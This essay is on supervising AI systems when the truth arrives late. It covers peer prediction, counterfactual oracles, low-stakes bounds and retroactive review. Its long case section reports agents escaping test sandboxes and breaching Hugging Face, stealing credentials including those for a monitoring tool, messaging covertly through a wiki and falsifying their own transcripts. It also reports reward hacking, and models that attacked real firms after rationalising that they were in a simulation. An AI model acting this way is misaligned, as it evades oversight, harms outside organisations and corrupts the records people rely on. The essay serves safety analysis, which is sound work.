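Qiu and colleagues prove that if the models and experts share the same prior beliefs, answering honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives the models a higher score. But an honest answer only reflects what the model believes, which may be false. If all the models learned the same false claim from the same web pages, repeating it will help predict the other answers, and a model that recognizes the error may score worse for pointing it out. The slides describe a related weakness, which is that a model has no incentive to report information that only it has. That information may be what people would most like to learn from a very capable system.

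The proof also doesn't cover models that lie together. In one test with four models, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better than them. With a smaller expert, the honest models still did better against two deceivers, and results were mixed against three.

### Markets without an outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply a similar idea to forecasting. Forecasters take turns, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The organiser then pays most forecasters according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, using the final forecast in place of the truth. If the previous forecast was q₀, the new one is q and the final one is r, the payment is

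r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 60% earns 0.06 if the final forecast is 70% and loses 0.06 if it is 40%.

The final forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the person making it has seen all the others. Someone forecasting just before the end could profit by misleading the last forecaster, so the last few forecasters get a flat fee instead. If anyone earlier tries to mislead, enough new information should arrive before the market closes to cancel the effect.

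If everyone repeats the same forecast, nobody improves on anyone else and the payments are zero, which removes one temptation to collude. But a group that consistently swapped "yes" and "no" would also be in equilibrium. The guarantee of honesty depends on forecasters sharing the same prior beliefs and having information that is independent conditional on the true answer. Fifty copies of a model that have all read the same faulty report contribute only one piece of information, and the final forecast will repeat the report's mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test their market in practice.

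Settling an ordinary market at its closing price is harder to justify. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble, because nothing outside the market determines whether the price is right. The organisers of one prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate settled it this way when the replications took too long. The market correctly predicted 75% of the results, but the traders had expected real results to decide their winnings, so its accuracy is not evidence that markets work without real results.

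A market that will eventually be tied to a real outcome can reward people long before that outcome is known. An investor may fund a promising idea years before it makes any money, because its value will rise as others come to expect success. AI developers could imitate this by rewarding a model for ideas that change a forecaster's predictions, provided that outcomes eventually determine the forecaster's own reward. At least occasional real tests are probably necessary, because without them the models could settle on any convention that keeps them in agreement.

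How much this small amount of ground truth helps depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose a model earns 1 point for sharing the group's error on an untested question and B points for a correct answer on a tested one. If developers test 1% of questions at random, a model that answers honestly instead of sharing the error gives up 0.99 points per question on average and gains 0.01B. Honesty earns more only if B is greater than 99. Rare tests could therefore be enough if they carry large rewards and models can't predict which questions developers will test. But if a model can recognise questions that no test could ever settle, it can keep sharing the group's error on them without losing any reward.

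### Forecasts that change the outcome

Real outcomes can also be misleading if people act on the forecast. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a model whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The model predicts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, decides it can't risk falling behind, and speeds up. The forecast scores well, but it may have caused the speed-up it predicted.

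*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates the effect with fictional companies whose profits depend partly on published forecasts. If a company would have made a profit of 6 without a forecast, publishing one changes its profit to 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 therefore leads to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 and is too low. A forecast of 10.5 leads to a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5 and is exactly right. A model trained to make accurate published forecasts would learn to forecast 10.5, which is 75% more than the company would have made without a forecast.

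Their solution is the *counterfactual oracle*, an AI system that is rewarded for an answer only when nobody reads it. On a small, random share of questions, the system hides the answer, and an automated process scores it once the outcome is known. On all the others, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before anyone sees its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle has no incentive to influence what happens after people read an answer, because that can no longer affect the reward. For the company above, the oracle does best by answering 6.

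In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, the oracle's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. This is as intended, since the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is often the most useful thing to know about a danger. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to prevent themselves from coming true. An ordinary score can count a successful warning as a mistake, as when a sepsis alarm leads to early treatment, but the counterfactual oracle is not penalized for such a warning.

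Only hidden answers produce labels, so a system that hides one answer in 100 needs about 44,100 questions to collect 441 labels. People must also go without the hidden answers, however urgent they are. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Someone still has to try a medical treatment to score a hidden answer about whether it works.

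Hiding answers also doesn't shorten the wait, because a ten-year forecast still takes ten years to score. A developer could get earlier labels by combining this design with recursive forecasting, but would then have to hide every forecast in the chain. In the election example, publishing even the October forecast could change how people vote in November.

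## What if the harm comes before the truth?

Waiting for an answer, or scoring a model against a substitute in the meantime, is safe only if the model can't do serious damage before the answer arrives. A label that arrives after the damage may help to explain it but can't prevent it. The danger of the delay depends on how much damage one decision can do and how many decisions the model makes before its developer can correct it.

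### The low-stakes setting

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a *low-stakes setting*, in which no handful of decisions matters much. People care only about how a system behaves on average, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A spam filter roughly fits this description. If it misjudges a new kind of message, it will annoy people for a few days, but its developer can retrain it before the mistakes add up to much.

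Suppose a system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, and let k be the latency, the number of decisions between an output and the first decision that training on its result can improve. Christiano compares the system with a model of similar ability that is aligned, meaning it does what people want. The goal is for the system's total loss relative to that model to be of order ρk√T, ignoring constant factors. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision would then approach zero as T grows.

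The cost of a decision includes everything that follows from it, on the assumption that the system behaves well from then on. Write Uₜ(y) for the value people can expect if the system gives output y at step t and behaves well afterwards. If yₜ is the system's actual output and y*ₜ is the aligned model's, then

total loss = sum over all steps of [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)]

This turns one total, which would be very hard to assess, into a separate loss for each decision, which training can try to reduce.

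### Why retraining might be enough

Developers usually worry that a model will receive inputs unlike those in its training data and behave badly. In a low-stakes setting they can tolerate this for a while. After k decisions, labels for the new inputs start to arrive, and the developer trains the model on them. Suppose for simplicity that the first labels are enough to fix the problem. Each change in the inputs then causes a loss of at most ρk. With a latency of 1,000 decisions, ten changes over a million decisions cause a total loss of at most 10,000ρ, or 1% of the worst possible loss. But if a new kind of input replaces the old one every 500 decisions, the labels for each kind always arrive after it has been replaced.

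The argument depends on a good training objective. If the labels don't reflect what people care about, retraining will make the model better at the wrong thing. Christiano chose this setting partly to isolate the problem of finding a good objective. He concedes that developers can't compute the true value of each decision, because some relevant facts emerge only years later. He would settle for a system that does as well as an aligned one, judged by the best estimates available when it acts.

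The proof also requires *convex* losses, which roughly means that a graph of the loss against the model's internal settings is bowl-shaped, so training that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck above the bottom. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover them. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them anyway, partly because training that misses the best settings should hurt aligned and misaligned models alike. His argument is plausible but doesn't guarantee the result.

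The system must also be unable to take an irreversible step, such as seizing resources from people or corrupting its own training, before retraining can change its behaviour.

An AI system can be unsafe even when each of its decisions has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still ruin such a world if people couldn't understand the steps. Each bad decision would do little harm, but no one would ever label it as bad.

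### A million decisions

Christiano's expression can be much less reassuring than it looks. If T = 1,000,000 and k = 1,000, then ρk√T is 1,000,000ρ, ignoring constants. A system that made every decision as badly as possible would lose ρT, which is also 1,000,000ρ, so at this latency the expression does not rule out even the worst possible performance.

Research on online learning, in which a system learns while it makes decisions, gives a better bound. The idea comes from Weinberger and Ordentlich's *On Delayed Prediction of Individual Sequences* (2002). Imagine 1,000 copies of the system taking turns. One copy handles decisions 1, 1,001, 2,001 and so on, and learns only from those. It therefore always has the label for its last decision before it makes the next one. Each copy makes T/k decisions with no effective delay, and its loss is of order ρ√(T/k). Adding up the k copies gives

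k × ρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT)

With the same numbers, this is about 31,600ρ, or 3% of the worst possible loss. Christiano's expression would fall to 3% only after the system had made a billion decisions.

The 3% figure allows for inputs that change in the most damaging way. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay does less damage when inputs are drawn at random from a fixed source, because it adds to the loss instead of multiplying it. The total would then be roughly ρ(√T + k), or 2,000ρ in the example, which is 0.2% of the worst possible loss.

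Because k counts decisions, a faster system has a longer latency even if the calendar delay stays the same. Suppose the labels in the example take a day to arrive. If the system runs 100 times faster, k rises from 1,000 to 100,000. T also grows a hundredfold over the same number of days, so ρ√(kT) remains the same share of the worst possible loss, but both are 100 times larger. The damage the system can do before its first correction, ρk, also grows a hundredfold. To keep ρk unchanged, the developer would need labels within about 14 minutes instead of a day. Christiano notes that his bound is meaningful only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

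### One act that cannot be undone

Both bounds become useless if one act can destroy most of what is at stake. If everything at stake is worth 1,000,000 and an ordinary mistake loses at most 1, the delayed-feedback bound allows a loss of about 31,600. But if one possible act could lose the whole 1,000,000, the largest loss per decision, ρ, rises to 1,000,000 and the bound rises to about 31.6 billion. That bound still holds, but it is far more than there is to lose.

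A good average doesn't prevent disaster either. If each of a million decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, even though the system behaves well 99.9999% of the time.

An act can be irreversible without being high-stakes, because the stakes depend on how much loss remains after people have repaired what they can. The Australian cyber agency ASD (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user and, without approval, took another customer off a waiting list. The assistant couldn't reverse this, but the customer lost only a place in the queue for a class.

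*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how a system could avoid disasters that it can't learn from afterwards. In the paper's model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the chance of avoiding it altogether is the product of all the payoffs. A system that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. The system can ask a mentor what to do, but the aim is to ask rarely.

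They prove that, in general, any system either keeps asking the mentor for help in a fixed share of rounds, however long it runs, or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They get a better result when the mentor's behavior is simple enough that a system could learn it if mistakes were harmless, and when the system can apply what it learns about one input to similar ones. For this case, they give an algorithm that asks for help when an input is unfamiliar. Over time, the share of rounds in which it asks and the gap between its safety and the mentor's both approach zero.

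This is encouraging for a system that works alongside people who know the job. But on an unsupervisable input, the mentor can't tell a good action from a bad one either, and the algorithm is only guaranteed to be about as safe as the mentor. A mentor who recognises that no one can evaluate an input could tell the system to do nothing, which helps if doing nothing is safe and the truth will be known later.

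### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the value of waiting before making decisions such as whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. When an act can't be undone and more information is coming, a simple comparison of expected benefits and costs makes acting now look too attractive, because it leaves out the value of being able to decide later.

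Suppose an action has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 60. Acting now gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 on average. If we can learn the truth by waiting, at a loss of 2, we can act only in the good case and gain 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 on average. Waiting would be the better choice whenever it loses less than 6.

The answer changes with what waiting reveals and what people can repair.

| Situation | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
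|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the truth | 3 | 7 |
| Waiting exposes half of the bad cases, with no false alarms | 3 | 4 |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 3 | 1 |
| Waiting reveals the truth, but people can also undo the action and limit the loss to 5 | 8.5 | 7 |

In this example, waiting is worthwhile even if the late evidence is imperfect, as long as it exposes more than a third of the bad cases. But if people can undo most of the damage, acting at once and correcting mistakes is better than waiting. Christiano's low-stakes setting describes this situation.

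Waiting for the truth also protects against misjudging the size of the loss. If the bad outcome caused a loss of 600 instead of 60, acting now would be worth −51 on average, while waiting would still be worth 7. This is useful for new AI systems because nobody has good estimates of the worst they could do.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

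| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
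| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and begins to contain them |

According to the journalists Metz and Stone, the agents did much of the work in 13 hours. OpenAI linked them to the intrusion nine days after it began. Before that, on 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

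The agents made a great many decisions in those nine days. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 notes and messages. Even if these were spread evenly over the ten weeks from mid-May, when the first messages appeared, the agents would have written about 1,000 a day. An agent can take many actions for each message it writes, so the latency, measured in decisions, must have run to many thousands.

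OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its staff had evidence of unauthorised internet access more than six weeks before the intrusion, so the delay had less to do with a lack of evidence than with how people interpreted what they had and whom they told. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't understand why the messages between agents mattered.

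Warning signs look clearer afterwards, so to judge whether staff made a bad decision on 27 June, we would need to know how many similar alerts came to nothing. But pausing usually has only a small downside. With the figures used above, where the harm is a loss of 60 and waiting is a loss of 2, pausing is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 30 chance of preventing the harm.

However, a pause has to last until people understand what went wrong. In early July, OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing within two days. The agents got out a day later through a different weakness. The staff had learned how the agents got out but not how persistently they would look for another way out.

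The incident also illustrates why Christiano's argument depends on a good objective. OpenAI's later review found that cheating had increased during the training runs that produced the models. In one case, an agent gained access to a program it was meant to recreate, copied it and earned a reward. Retraining a model more often on rewards like that would have reinforced the cheating faster.

The agents also threatened OpenAI's means of correction. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI could rebuild machines and Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but the agents had also downloaded four private collections of code. That is harder to put right because the owner can't easily confirm that every copy is gone.

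### The Medicare files

Three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's account. The model was researching public spending on medicines and should have used only published figures. OpenAI discovered the access in August, when it reread records of earlier training and testing because of the Hugging Face incident.

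Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. In Australian time, the delay breaks down like this:

| Part of the delay | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to a record of it by OpenAI's security team | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's first email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
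| From the email to the agency taking the website offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

The security team made its record by 12 August at the latest, so at least 34 of the 88 days passed after OpenAI knew. An earlier phone call, not better methods of detecting misbehaviour, would have shortened that part of the delay. OpenAI emailed an address for public tip-offs, and nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. The agency's own systems had not caught the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted an investigation to find out why.

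The first account was also wrong about credentials. In its September email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed any, but it later said the model had retrieved some. In both accounts, OpenAI said it had found no access to individual patients' records. So the four-week wait after the discovery had not produced a reliable account, and the website had remained online with the same weakness.

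The agency didn't need a full account to protect itself, because it could take the website offline on partial evidence and restore it if the warning proved mistaken. OpenAI seems to have accepted this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, telling a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

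Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that this had let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. That is much faster than the 83 days between the Medicare access and the first email. But the agents at Hugging Face did much of their work in 13 hours, so to prevent that sort of harm, an alarm has to stop a model automatically or reach someone who can stop it within minutes.

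Mandatory reporting could shorten the delay after a company discovers an incident, and Kwon said OpenAI would support it. Existing rules may miss some cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

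### Can developers lower the stakes?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on finding mistakes later, because it lacks safe feedback loops. In most fields, later experiments expose errors that earlier ones missed. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Developers who want to make a model more capable also get quick feedback, since they can train it, score it and adjust the training. But the real test of alignment is deployment, where a failure could be catastrophic.

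Bowkis and colleagues are particularly concerned about plans in which each generation of AI systems helps show that the next one is safe. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. That system would then help assess its successor. The researchers conclude that AI systems must be able to do this work reliably the first time.

Developers can often limit the harm a model does before the truth is known. If harm takes a month to appear, releasing a new model to only 1% of users for that month reduces k, because the model makes about 1% as many decisions before the evidence arrives. Keeping backups and letting an agent work on copies of files reduces ρ. A bank can hold a large transfer for three days before the money leaves, and if anyone discovers fraud in that time, the customer loses nothing.

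Staged release is most valuable when the truth emerges only in use, so that waiting alone reveals nothing. In the earlier example, suppose a developer takes the action at 5% of full scale, which puts 3 at risk instead of 60. If this trial reveals the truth, and delaying the other 95% loses proportionally as much value as before, the plan is worth 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 7 = 6.8 on average. Acting at full scale immediately is worth 3, and waiting without a trial is worth 1.

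The trial has to be large enough and similar enough to full use. If a model makes 10,000 decisions in the first stage without a serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of serious failures. That rate would still allow 3,000 of them over ten million decisions. Some harms appear only at scale, as when thousands of agents start to cooperate. A model might also behave well while little is at stake and badly once it has more power.

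Holding periods help only if the truth becomes known before they end, and delay can itself cause irreversible harm, as when a patient needs treatment today. Developers also can't stage every release. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

The reply seems right for everyday decisions such as payments, software changes and most advice, and developers could probably make many more of these decisions low-stakes than they do now. The reply is much weaker for the release of a system that might escape from its testing environment. Both OpenAI incidents happened during training and testing, when a model is supposed to be unable to affect anyone outside the company. A developer can learn safely from a first stage only if the system can't escape during it, and the developer has to judge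 whether it can before the stage begins.

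## Can later, more capable overseers review what earlier systems did?

OpenAI discovered the Medicare access by rereading records it had held for about two months. This is *retroactive review*, in which better-equipped people or systems later examine stored records of what an AI system did. It can supply a late label when no outside event will, as long as the records contain the evidence and the reviewer can recognise it.

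### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether its Claude models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search, begun on 23 July, through 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. It sent notices to all three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

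In the tests, Claude was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access. But the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, and neither company knew. In the most serious incident, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

Anthropic therefore had evidence of the first incident for about three months before anyone asked the question that would have revealed it. The company concedes that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who welcomed the review but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring.

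These incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, so a random audit of 100 runs would have had a 0.4% chance of including one. An audit would have needed about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. Anthropic could search all the runs within a day or two because it was looking for something specific. The same search would not have found a model that cheated without going online, or one that gave subtly bad advice.

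The records also included the models' written reasoning, which helped Anthropic understand what it had found. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The third and newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Someone who saw only the damage might have treated all three as the same failure. Anthropic cautions that the three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they can't show that newer models behave better.

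### OpenAI's fifty petabytes

OpenAI's review is much larger. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the company is working back, one month at a time, through about 50 petabytes of training and testing records. OpenAI estimates that a person would need 66 million years to read that much plain text. After a broad search, AI systems narrow the results in three passes, and human investigators then examine each remaining case. The work uses about 7,000 specialised processors and costs over $500,000 a day.

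By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations. It sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or made its services less available, and it says it errs on the side of notifying. A notice does not necessarily mean a model reached private information.

Finding an incident now seems to take much longer than reporting it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that in June OpenAI's agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public data on past bushfires. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September, at least 91 days later, and told the state government within a few days, after a 48-hour review. In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI took at least four weeks after the discovery to send its first email.

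OpenAI told ITPro that it was prioritising cases by how they affected others and how severely (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). This order makes sense for warning victims, but it makes the results hard to use as a measure of how often agents misbehave. One month into the review, OpenAI had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. That is somewhat reassuring because OpenAI was looking for severe cases first, but the company expects to find more incidents, some of them many months old, according to newmoney's *AI agents*.

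The published counts also measure different things. The newsletter thezvi cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face intrusion one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These counts can't be combined into a failure rate, because they cover possible incidents that nobody has fully examined, allegations in a lawsuit and organisations that received a notice. To estimate a failure rate, OpenAI would need people to read a random sample of the records that its AI systems had cleared.

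Outsiders have found some of the activity without access to OpenAI's records. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found agents using a German wiki to exchange messages, which OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose. The activity stopped abruptly after visits that the researchers linked to OpenAI, and they took this as a sign that its staff had found out. A second Fortune article (2026) describes close to 30 edits that agents made between May and July to a chemistry wiki run by a high school teacher. Records like these provide an independent check on a developer's account, but only for actions that left traces on other people's websites.

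### METR's six days at OpenAI

After a search finds suspicious records, someone still has to work out what happened and why. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to do this for the Hugging Face intrusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they worked in unusual detail.

| Part of the investigation | Amount |
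|---|---|
| Investigators | 3 |
| Days at OpenAI's offices | 6, over three visits |
| Agent transcripts | About 1,300, many of them millions of words or word fragments long |
| Messages and files exchanged by agents | Over 70,000 |
| Cost of running the AI analysts | About $400,000, in free credits from OpenAI |
| Analysis written by the AI analysts | Well over 1,000 pages |

The cost works out at about $300 per transcript. If Anthropic's 141,006 runs were as long, reading them all this closely would have cost around $43 million.

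The investigators could not read this much material themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR found these agents unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

More subtly, the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as harmless. The first analyst's report did not make clear that this description was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to check the report, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents had approved the change. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the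 AI analysis was "very credulous".

This is a serious weakness in a reviewer, because a system that has done something wrong may have written a persuasive justification for it. The analysts also ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as about 5% of the agents in the attack they were reviewing. METR noticed no case of an analyst lying but could not rule it out. Different instructions improved the results somewhat, but METR believes a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

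Even simple counts depended on how the investigators worded the question. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other kinds of tampering.

Seeing more records also changed the findings. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, including some the investigators already had. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told The Indian Express that they learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. The review would have missed this if it had ended after two days, as originally planned.

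The investigators checked how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the main message board. This is a good check that other reviewers could easily copy, but it can't cover messages sent through undiscovered channels or periods outside the review. OpenAI limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, although its agents compromised more of its own systems after that date. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, thought this later part was probably more important.

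Even so, three people could not have understood an incident on this scale in six days without the AI analysts. The analysts are better suited to finding passages for people to read than to deciding whether an agent behaved acceptably.

### When does a second look help?

A later reviewer with the same information and abilities as the first will mostly repeat the first verdict, so a useful second review needs something new. In Anthropic's case, another company's disclosure raised a new question. A new outcome can also help. If a program fails after a year of use, engineers can trace the fault to a particular change and search for the same mistake in everything else the model wrote.

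Better tools can reveal evidence that earlier reviews missed. Anti-doping authorities stored samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics, and in 2016 the International Olympic Committee retested many of them with methods that could detect steroids for longer after an athlete had taken them. Dozens of athletes who had passed four or eight years earlier now failed, and many lost their medals. The retests were possible because the laboratories had kept the physical samples and not only the original results.

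Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed its records of the July activity through a new monitoring system. The system examines patterns inside the model, then has other models check its reasoning and actions, and then has agents read the whole transcript. In the replay, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

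The replay is a backtest of a system that OpenAI built after learning how the incident had unfolded, so an unexpected incident is a better test. One came in September, when another model got onto the internet during training. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. That is encouraging, but judging the system would also require knowing how many false alarms it raises and how many incidents it misses. An early alert is also useful only if it leads someone to act, which the one on 27 June did not.

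Greater ability is the least tested of these advantages. In both companies' reviews, the hard part was finding the right records. Once someone found them, a competent person could see that breaking into a real company was wrong. The companies had too many records to supervise, which is different from having outputs that nobody could judge.

Suppose a model proposes a research plan in 2026 and no expert can tell whether it is sound. A much more capable model might find a flaw in 2030 by reviewing the plan and the experiments behind it. If people can check the flaw once the later model points it out, as they can with an invalid step in a proof, they don't have to trust that model. Otherwise, they need some other reason to believe it over the earlier one.

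### Shared mistakes and hindsight

A second review is worth less if both systems make the same mistakes. Suppose one reviewer misses 20% of faults and a better one misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, 2% of faults get past both, so the second review finds 90% of the faults the first one missed. If the better reviewer misses only faults that the first one also missed, 10% get past both, and the second review finds only 50% of the faults the first one missed.

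Developers can measure the overlap by how far the real figure lies from the lower extreme towards the higher one. If 6% of faults get past both reviewers, the figure is halfway from 2% to 10%, so the overlap is 0.5. This calculation requires a set of known faults, which the developer may have planted. Two generations of models from one company may share much of their training data, and the older model may even have helped to train the newer one. Developers can reduce the overlap by using a model from another company or a reviewer that works differently, such as a program that checks network records instead of reading the agents' explanations.

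Knowing the outcome can also distort a review, as it might for anyone now judging OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June. In a fair test, reviewers would see that alert mixed with similar ones that led to no incident, without anything written afterwards, and decide which alerts justified stopping the system. The same precautions would help when reviewing an AI system's decisions, especially if the verdicts will become training labels.

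No reviewer can settle a question that depends on context nobody recorded. For example, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, so a transcript could look like a successful exercise against a fictional company. To tell that the company was real, a reviewer also had to know what the test machine was connected to.

### What to keep, and why people object

Reviewers need more than a conversation log to reconstruct what information the system had, what it did and what it was able to do.

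| What to keep | What reviewers may be unable to tell without it |
|---|---|
| Instructions and other inputs | Whether someone told the system to do it |
| Outputs, and actions with their results and times | What the system did, and in what order |
| Written reasoning | What the system appeared to believe |
| The exact model version, in a form that still runs | Whether it would do the same again |
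| The environment, including permissions and internet access | Whether a target was real, and what else was within reach |
| Alerts and staff decisions | Why nobody stopped it |

METR's investigators lacked several of these. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted it after the incident. That was a reasonable safety precaution, but it meant nobody could rerun the model under slightly different conditions to find out what had caused its behaviour.

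METR also found that the agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These were small, obvious tests, but a search with AI classifiers had missed some known cases, and more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. Developers therefore need to store records where the system under review can't alter them, and preferably collect some evidence from outside that system, such as network traffic.

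Privacy is the most serious argument against keeping these records. OpenAI notes that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone looks at several interactions together, which is a reason to keep them. But it also notes that customers have had to let the provider retain sensitive content for safety monitoring in order to use some recent models, which conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. A hospital, for example, may have no right to give an AI company patient records to search again in three years.

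OpenAI offers some customers *zero data retention*, except that it keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review and reporting. In its commitment to the arrangement, OpenAI said it planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, a system intended to strengthen safeguards while customers keep control of their information. Checking data as it passes through protects privacy better than storing it. But a check that runs once can only look for problems that someone has already thought of, and Anthropic's review succeeded because Anthropic could examine old records with a new question in mind.

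Removing names is a compromise that can cause problems of its own. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that OpenAI's agents copied 53 images to outside websites. ChatGPT users had uploaded the images, and OpenAI had used them in training. OpenAI had anonymised them, so it could not match them to accounts to warn the people concerned. Someone outside the company could hold the key that links records to accounts and release it only in a case like this, but the key would also need protecting.

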